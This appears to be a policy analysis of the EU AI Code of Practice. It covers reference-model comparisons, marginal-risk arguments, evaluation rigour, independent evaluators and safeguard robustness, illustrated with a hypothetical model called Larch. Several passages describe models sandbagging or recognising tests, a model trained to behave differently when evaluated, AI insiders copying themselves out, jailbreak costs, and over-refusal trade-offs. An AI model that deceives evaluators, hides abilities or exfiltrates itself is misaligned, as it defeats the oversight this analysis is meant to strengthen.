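The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long experience with approval by comparison. Most regulated medical devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), according to *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more "predicates", devices already legally on sale for a similar use. The new device can then become a predicate for the next one. *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, from the National Center for Health Research, reports that artificial joints and infusion pumps have come to market this way, without the fuller review, which is similar to the one for new medicines.

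*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, examined 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those 127 (44 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

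Everhart and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11 per cent later had a Class I or II recall, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. Devices that cited predicates with ongoing recalls had a 14 per cent higher relative risk of recall. MedTech Dive reports that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 per cent more likely than average to be recalled, while devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled.

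The Hill reported that Kadakia called the use of recalled predicates a loophole that lets safety problems "propagate for years and years". The FDA replied that it acts against a device with a recalled predicate, and may refuse clearance, if the manufacturer hasn't adequately fixed the root cause of the recall. It also pointed to clearer guidance on what it expects before a device goes on sale. The reply is partly persuasive, because a manufacturer may cite a recalled device in order to sell a repaired version. But if the repairs had usually worked, the recall rate for devices with recalled predicates should have been much closer to that of the controls.

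Neither study proves that comparison caused the recalls. Some kinds of device may be harder to make safe, and matching can't remove every such difference. The studies also cover inherited defects, not gradual drift. Inherited defects are a likely problem for AI too, since a wording that gets past Larch's filter may well work on Larch Mini. The finding on older predicates suggests that a product with a long record of use makes a better reference, which is another reason to compare new models with Larch and not with a recent successor.

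Under the Code, a model can no longer serve as a reference once there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code is stricter here than the American rules for medical devices, which allowed manufacturers to keep citing devices with Class I recalls. But the FDA reviews each comparison before the new device goes on sale, while the Code lets the provider judge its own comparison, and the AI Office may not see the reasons until the day of release.

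### When rivals already sell something similar

A provider can also compare its model with other companies' products. It may argue that the model is acceptable because it adds little danger when rivals offer much the same abilities. The added danger is called marginal risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use this argument in their voluntary policies, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* devotes a section to it. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety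 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI was still applying the existing version to Astra on 1 September.

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this kind of argument as an excuse that points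 to worse competitors.

The argument is sometimes right. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, keeping a new one off the market may prevent very few attacks. It could also send customers to a company with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not stopping development unilaterally.

But every company can use this argument at once to excuse its own model. In the earlier biological example, an unprotected model added 45 expected deaths a year, against a limit of ten. Suppose two companies each sell such a model, and attackers who can't use one will use the other. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would save nobody, although the two models together cause all 45 deaths.

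A second model can also add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. If each model's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attackers, and the safeguards fail independently, 19 per cent of attackers who try both models will get through, compared with 10 per cent of those who try only one. A provider that relies on marginal risk also has to judge its rivals' safeguards, usually without access to their unprotected models or test results.

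Appendix 2 largely rules out this argument, because a signatory rarely has a rival's parameters. Measure 4.1 is less clear, because a signatory could interpret risks "stemming from the model" as only the risk its model adds. Measure 3.1 even lists the abilities of other models on the market as useful background information. But the AI Office supervises all the providers on the EU market and can require each of them to improve its safeguards. It therefore has little reason to accept a rival's weak safeguards as a baseline, even though Anthropic or OpenAI may be unable to change them.

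Models that people have already downloaded are different, because no regulator can recall every copy. Commitment 6 of the Code reflects this by exempting a model from the security requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable parameters. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But unlike a safe reference model, the downloadable model does not need to have acceptable risks, so one reckless release can exempt every weaker model from the security requirements.

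## When is a model evaluation good enough to rely on?

Risk tiers, estimates of harm and comparisons with older models all start from test results. A provider that tests badly can follow every other step of the Code and still misjudge the danger. The European Commission's text of the Code therefore sets a quality standard for model evaluations in Appendix 3. The standard applies to the full assessment before release, but not to the quicker checks that providers run during development.

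### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. Suppose Larch solves 45 of 50 hacking challenges. If the solutions were on the web when the provider collected its training data, Larch may have learned the answers rather than the skill. The glossary's precautions include keeping test questions out of the training data, using large enough samples and repeating the test under different conditions.

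An evaluation has external validity if its result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. For example, the model Larch might break into a copy of a grid operator's network with nobody watching the alarms. The score would be accurate for that test, but it might overstate what Larch could do against a real operator, whose staff could cut the attacker off. A provider can deal with this by recording how the test differs from the real setting and testing in several settings.

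Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. If the provider reports 90 per cent and the AI Office gets 60 per cent on the same challenges, the difference may be due to a prompt that the provider did not record.

These aims can conflict, because publishing a test lets others repeat it, but later models may then train on it, which ruins its internal validity. The glossary's solution is to release test materials securely to the AI Office. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, keeps a separate set of tasks private and regularly compares each model's results on those with its results on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks has probably seen some of them in training.

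### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, more computing time, better prompts or further training. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the provider's own risk scenarios, and must test the model in the way customers will use it.

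If one of Larch's scenarios involves a criminal group with ten programmers, a tester who types single questions into a chat window has not matched what the group could do with Larch. The testers would need to build software that lets Larch run programs, read the results and try again. They would also need it if customers are going to connect Larch to such software, or if customers already do this with similar models and the provider can't rule out that they will do it with Larch.

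Suppose Larch scores 60 per cent on a test of attack skills with a standard setup, and 85 per cent with tools that its provider has adapted for it. If a higher risk tier began at 80 per cent, Larch's tier would depend on the setup used.

The higher score is the better guide to risk if customers or attackers could build a similar setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. The Code allows comparison with an older model, but that comparison would be unreliable if the two models were tested in different setups. In this example, changing the setup moves the score by 25 points, nearly twice the 13-point difference between Larch and its tenth successor.

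### When the model recognises the test

Elicitation can also fail because the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Appendix 3 requires providers to minimise the risk of such deception. To sandbag, a model needs some way of telling a test from real use.

Current models have some ability to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the two using the internal activity of six models. At the best point in each model, it scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that the models behave differently when tested, since a model could register the difference without acting on it.

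Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers increased or reduced models' awareness of being tested. In some, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

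An evaluation can understate or overstate a model's risk. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A provider therefore can't correct for the problem just by adding a margin to the measured risk.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was a sound decision, since a good score would have been hard to interpret. A provider in the same position has no evidence of safety from that test and should not record the risk as low just because nobody found a problem.

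### Do the tests cover the right abilities?

Even a rigorous test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. The Code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities (behavioural tendencies) that could be sources of systemic risk, including offensive cyber skills and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the list, which they condensed to 13 capabilities and nine propensities. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to decide which items each question tested. To check the method, they had people classify a sample of 597 questions.

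On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as fact, and 31.2 per cent tested for unreliable performance, leaving about 7 per cent for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, although these abilities are central to loss of control, one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

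The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. Five of the six cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness or social bias, and the sixth is a set of very hard expert questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, and their sample did not include the specialised biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic already used. So the study is good evidence that a provider can't meet the Code with well-known general benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about the private tests that providers run for dangerous abilities.

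More suitable public tests now exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four compulsory risks. The researchers tested 18 models on four rewordings of each item and on a version set in a simulated work situation, with documents and pressure to finish a task. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of its average.

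Some of that fall would occur even if the wording made no difference. If a model responds safely 90 per cent of the time and its five responses are independent, all five will be safe only 59 per cent of the time, which puts the worst-case score 31 points below the average. Human reviewers also found that 17 per cent of sampled alterations did not preserve the original harm. But someone trying to misuse a model can reword a request as often as they like, so the worst-case score is still a better measure of the danger than the average.

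### From a test score to a laboratory

The best public evidence on external validity comes from biology. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLMs help beginners do real laboratory work.

In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The graders did not know who had used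 a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A regulator who had seen only the benchmarks might have expected the group with models to do much better.

However, the models may still have helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

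The range is wide because so few people finished. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group. Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. In the earlier biological example, the model passed if it multiplied an attacker's chance of success by no more than about 7.7, and this whole range is below that limit. If the limit had been 1.5, the trial could not have shown whether the model passed. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), France's national institute for AI evaluation similarly advises testers with limited resources to establish first how the result would affect a decision.

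The result also applies only to the people and models in the trial. The participants suited a scenario about amateurs, but not one about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same models. Participants struggled to get accurate answers to specific questions about genetic sequences, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. The last session was in August 2025, and providers had moved on to newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A trial like this is more useful for checking whether benchmarks predict real help than for clearing a particular model for release.

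### One success or sixteen in a row

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try, which understates some risks and overstates others.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google measured how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people. Their benchmark has 544 questions in sets of four close variants. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers took six answers to each question from 18 models, and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times.

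The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8 per cent of the sets. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a set at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The benchmark makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People answered only 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. The pattern of errors is still informative. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models do much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. A tester who happened to leave out those questions would find the model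 almost perfect.

For a dangerous ability, the relevant figure is often the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. If Larch finds a usable flaw in one attempt out of five, its single-try score is 20 per cent. An attacker who can try 16 times has a 97 per cent chance of finding one.

Retries matter even more for long attacks. In the earlier example, a model that got each of ten steps right 60 per cent of the time completed the attack in only 0.6 per cent of cases. If the attacker can try each step up to four times, and can tell when it has worked, the success rate rises to 77 per cent. It would be much lower if a failed step set off an alarm. A provider therefore has to decide from its risk scenario how many tries an attacker would get, and report the score for that number. Safeguards have to work every time, so the relevant measure for them is consistency.

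### The people who run the tests

Appendix 3 also requires a testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It suggests that suitable expertise could be shown by a PhD or recognised publications, having developed a published evaluation method, three years of relevant work, or equivalent experience. A professional hacker with no degree could therefore test Larch, but the team would also need somebody who understands power stations.

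The evaluation team needs enough access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. If testers have only the public version and it refuses every request, they learn nothing about its abilities. They may also need to see the model's internal activity and written reasoning, particularly if they suspect that it can tell when it is being tested. Wider access raises the risk of leaks, so the provider has to secure it.

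The usual period of at least 20 business days is an example, not a fixed minimum, and it has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. Four weeks might be enough to run Larch through an existing set of hacking challenges, but it would not be enough to build a realistic copy of a power station's network first, or to repeat the biology trial, whose laboratory sessions alone took twice as long.

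The provider must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise, good information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. The provider may not store or analyse what they type into the model without their permission. Without this rule, Larch's provider could collect the evaluators' attack prompts and train Larch to refuse those prompts and little else.

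The Code has two exceptions. One covers models that are similarly safe to a reference model. The other applies if the provider looks early and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Larch's provider could then rely on its own tests, but would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. During the drafting, the European think tank interface proposed a similar rule that allowed exemptions only after a failed four-week search. The weak point of the second exception is that the provider writes the call, and may well find nobody if it offers a low fee and an impossible deadline.

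### Which outsiders are independent?

Under the Code, an independent evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. This definition clearly excludes a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it excludes a small testing company that earns 5 per cent of its income from Larch's provider, or one that earns 80 per cent.

The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts responded positively but raised concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views,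 which may change. A common scale would make it harder for Larch's provider to claim that no qualified evaluator had applied, but someone would still have to set the minimum score.

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for a model close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters. It takes no payment that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and conclusions. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a public report, but they can't have unfavourable findings removed. If SecureBio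 removes anything, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", which misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

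AEF-1 also does not explicitly bar a provider's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. The announcements do not indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Code's definition has much the same gap, because it concerns dependence on the provider whose model is being tested. Its mention of "suitable conflict of interest policies" could be read to cover competitors.

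These cases are evidence of weak disclosure rules, not of biased results. A strict rule would also make the Code's requirement for expertise harder to meet. Many of the people who know how to test these models learned at the companies that make them, and they would have to wait four years before evaluating a former employer. A compromise that Bak-Coleman describes from American heart medicine would suit AI better. Experts with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluator who recently left Larch's provider could help design the tests and leave the verdict to colleagues.

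### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation, a newer approach, gives outsiders much more access. Independent evaluators work with a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, much as employees do. The heads of leading AI companies called for it in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes their commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

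Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems with short tests. They would have more than 20 days, and they could examine records of how employees use an unreleased model. Because those records come from real work, they would be useful even if the model can recognise tests. But evaluators who spend months among a company's staff and hope to be invited back may become reluctant to criticise it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and to let them publish where they disagree with each other or with the company. It also opposes embedding any evaluator that has other significant business with AI companies.

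The AI Office has not yet taken a position. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include which records evaluators should see, who should grade the evaluators, when a provider may delay or censor a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. Until the Office has answers, a provider's claim that it has embedded evaluators could mean anything from giving them a workspace and a login to giving them full access.

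### What a reader can check

An outsider can judge a test only if the provider describes it properly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, then proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. They think the standard would be easy to extend to other risks, such as cyberattacks.

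Suppose the provider's report on Larch states only that the model scored 40 per cent on an attack test. Under STREAM, the report would also have to cover:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would have counted as dangerous or safe;
- how many tasks it had, and how the provider graded them;
- which version of Larch took it, with which safeguards and what elicitation;
- how many times the provider ran it, and how uncertain the result is;
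- how human experts did on the same tasks, or why no such comparison was possible;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

These details can change what the score means. Larch's 40 per cent is alarming if experts get 35 per cent. It is much less alarming if they get 90 per cent, unless the provider tested a version of Larch that refused half the tasks.

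STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a provider could score well by clearly describing a poor test. The AI Office would still benefit, because it could see that the test was poor. When details could help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the provider give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving details out of a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

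### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If Larch breaks into the copied network once, and nobody leaked the solution or made a grading error, Larch has the ability to do it. More testing could show how often it succeeds, but could not undo this finding. The finding does not establish that Larch would cause harm because, as in the biology trial, people may get less help from a model than its scores suggest.

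If Larch fails an evaluation, it may lack the ability being tested. But the testers may also have used poor tools, stopped too early, chosen the wrong tasks or worked with a version that refused to help, or the model may have held back. The more likely the testers were to find the ability if Larch had it, the stronger the evidence that Larch lacks it.

Suppose the AI Office initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Larch can attack a power grid without human help. Testers then report, truthfully, that they found no sign of this ability. If their methods would detect it 70 per cent of the time, the chance that Larch has it falls to about 23 per cent. If their methods would detect it 95 per cent of the time, the same report lowers the chance to about 5 per cent.

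Providers could estimate that detection rate by giving testers a model with a known hidden ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that researchers have already trained a model to act differently when it recognises a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it does with real users. A testing team that regularly missed the hidden abilities of such models would have little basis for declaring Larch harmless. Finding them would give the team better evidence, though Larch might hide things in a different way.

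The number of attempts matters as well. If Larch fails all 60 attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below 5 per cent. But if the true rate is 3 per cent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, with elicitation as good as the attacker's.

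Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is strongest when the model falls far short of it. If Larch Mini can't write a working program even with every tool and plenty of time, no plausible improvement in testing would show it to be an expert attacker. A score ten points below a threshold is weaker evidence, because a better test setup might make up the difference.

A provider that places Larch in tier 2 is claiming that the model lacks tier 3 abilities. To support that claim, the provider needs strong elicitation, many attempts and some estimate of what its testers would miss. If it can't supply these, it can treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. It then has to show that its tier 3 safeguards work, rather than that the model lacks the abilities.

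## How can a regulator tell whether mitigations are sufficient?

A provider that can't show that its model lacks a dangerous ability has to rely on its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 scored far higher on cyber tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the model Anthropic released to the public, has classifiers, programs that detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is about as good at these tasks as Opus 4.8 while the classifiers work, but attackers get much stronger help if they fail. After fears of such a failure arose, the US government moved to have two models withdrawn that month. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this response as improvised.

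### Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3

Measure 5.1 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a safeguard that works only when nobody attacks it is not appropriate. The measure's two examples of adversarial pressure are jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give help it should refuse, and further training that weakens the model's refusals. The measure also lists eight kinds of mitigation, such as filtering requests and limiting access to vetted users, but none is compulsory.

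The measure doesn't specify an attacker or a length of time, so "sufficiently" can only mean enough to make the risk acceptable under the provider's own criteria. Companies' own standards have had the same gap. In May 2025, Anthropic's standard required the company to show that its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's weapons-related abilities. Anthropic listed seven criteria and acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret the overall standard in several ways. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no quantitative threshold for such safeguards in the company's framework.

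Appendix 3.3 requires the provider's tests to take into account whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Larch's first filter worked as planned on the day of release, but attackers got around it within a week. They have not got around the new filter so far. But if the provider is about to connect Larch to new tools, it also has to consider whether the filter will recognise harmful requests that involve them.

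Tests of a mitigation must be more thorough the more the provider's judgement depends on it. Under this rule, Fable 5's classifiers would need very thorough testing, while a filter on a model that has little programming ability would need little. The Model Report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which helps the AI Office see how much depends on the safeguards. The report must also explain how each safety mitigation meets Measure 5.1 and what the mitigation's limitations are.

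### Hosted and downloadable models

Measure 5.1 also requires providers to take account of how they release a model. If Larch runs on its provider's computers, the provider can filter requests, check customers' identities, close suspicious accounts and repair a faulty filter, but it can do none of this once people can download the model. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that users of a downloaded model can turn off outside filters and monitoring, and train away its refusals in private.

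Only the safeguards the provider built into the model remain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists the weaknesses of these safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Refusal training may be less robust in downloadable models. With modest effort, people may be able to restore knowledge that developers tried to remove after training. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but it is hard to do so without also losing knowledge useful for medicine.

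A provider that wants to release Larch for download should therefore judge the risk as if attackers had already removed every safeguard they can. If the risk is acceptable only with the filter, hosting is the only acceptable way to release Larch. The evidence for a downloadable release also has to cover a much longer period, because a provider can fix a failed hosted filter by the next day, while a downloaded model has to withstand years of attacks, including some that nobody has invented yet. The Code's examples include holding back the parameters at first, which gives the provider time to learn from misuse of the hosted version before it irreversibly releases them.

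The safeguards on a hosted model are only as effective as the security of its files, because theft of those files has much the same effect as an unplanned public release.

### The attacker in the Security Goal

For theft, the Code does describe the attacker. Measure 6.1 requires each provider to write a Security Goal stating which attackers its security must stop. These include insiders, outside groups that don't work for a state, and any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. Such an outside group has about ten professionals, several months and up to €1 million. The European Commission's text adds that the group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks.

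Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves outside the company. The Code lists security measures, such as encrypting stored parameters. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Describing the attacker makes "adequate" testable. A provider can hire ten professionals, give them the time and money described, and see whether they get the files. If they do, the provider's security is inadequate. If they fail, a reviewer can still object that the team had only three weeks or had to build its attack infrastructure from scratch. Without the description, the provider and the reviewer could only argue about whether the test was hard enough.

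The wording also allows for attackers who use AI, because the group need only be "roughly comparable" to ten professionals. Three people with Larch are as productive as thirty, so they would exceed that level.

### Naming an attacker for safety mitigations

Larch's provider must keep the model's files safe from a group with €1 million, but Measure 5.1 does not specify whether the model's filter must stop somebody with €100. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for FAR.AI, estimated in July that finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A thief gains more than a jailbreaker, because a thief keeps the model for good while a jailbreak may stop working when the provider repairs the safeguard, but that hardly justifies a difference between a few hundred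 dollars and a million euros.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would set the description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The Code's description of a thief already covers most of these. Knowledge of the field would need more attention for biological weapons, because a trained virologist may need one answer from a model, while a beginner needs weeks of help.

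For Larch, the attacker might be a team of ten experienced hackers who don't know power stations and have three months, €100,000 and ordinary customer accounts. The filter would be sufficiently robust if such a team could not get Larch to perform the tasks the blackout scenario depends on. Ten people can work about 5,000 hours in three months. The provider's testers spent 200 hours on the new filter, about 4 per cent of that, so a reviewer would have a specific reason to ask for more testing.

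The AI Office may already be able to ask for such a description. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the provider's scenarios, and Appendix 3.3 makes safeguard tests part of the same evaluations. A provider could reply that Appendix 3.2 applies only to measuring the model's abilities. It could also choose a weak attacker for its scenarios, unless the Office published a minimum description of the attacker for each compulsory risk.

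OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already covers lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents. For biology, it distinguishes a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios private because they could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them from the public but not from the AI Office.

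A description like the one for theft would still leave out two things. First, people who misuse models can share what they learn, so a method that took one skilled person months to find may take the next person no effort. The budget therefore has to reflect everyone who might contribute to the search. Second, loss of control may involve no human attacker. OpenAI separately assesses harmful cyber actions that Astra might take without any user asking for them, and a number of people, months and euros can't describe that danger.

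### Blocked requests and wrongful refusals

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of harmful requests that it stops. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports biology results from the company's own tests and from SecureBio's:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: most severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: requests with both good and harmful uses handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
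| OpenAI: harmless requests not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

SecureBio's figure for harmful requests is 17 points below OpenAI's figure for the most severe requests. SecureBio tested a version with further safeguards, which should have made its figure higher, while OpenAI measured only the model's own responses. The two organisations used different requests and may disagree about which ones a model should refuse. A legal minimum of 95 per cent would therefore mean little unless the regulator also chose the requests. The measure also counts every failure equally, although SecureBio noted in an earlier assessment that the answers a model does give can differ substantially in risk.

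The share of harmless requests a filter refuses also matters, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every harmful request. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as its predecessor. Suppose a service receives a million harmless biology questions and 100 harmful ones a month, of the same kinds as in the test. The older model would stop 66 harmful questions and refuse 10,000 harmless ones, while Astra would stop 83 and refuse 47,000. The 37,000 extra refusals may be justified if one of the 17 additional harmful requests stopped could lead to an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome is a stomach upset.

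Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off for Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers because the model has stronger cyber abilities. The classifiers still block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. Measure 5.1 sets no limit on wrongful refusals, although one of the Code's recitals encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing medical benefits. Wrongful refusals can also make people less safe, for example if Larch won't help a grid operator repair the flaws that attackers are looking for.

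### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose Larch's provider sends its filter 3,000 harmful requests and the filter stops them all. The provider can then be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean results (0.999 to the power of 3,000) is only about 5 per cent. For any large number of trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

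That limit is less reassuring when attackers can try many times. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 5 per cent chance of any success, the failure rate has to be below about 0.05 per cent. Showing this takes nearly 6,000 trials without a failure, and for the same 5 per cent target, testers need roughly 60 such trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the provider wrote 30 harmful requests and reworded each 100 times, and the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the provider has run only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 10 per cent.

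An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more seriously. Such a person learns from each refusal, changes approach and repeats whatever works, rather than picking requests at random. The failure rate then depends on the attacker as well as the filter. After one success, the attacker's next request may have a high chance of succeeding, even if 3,000 random requests failed.

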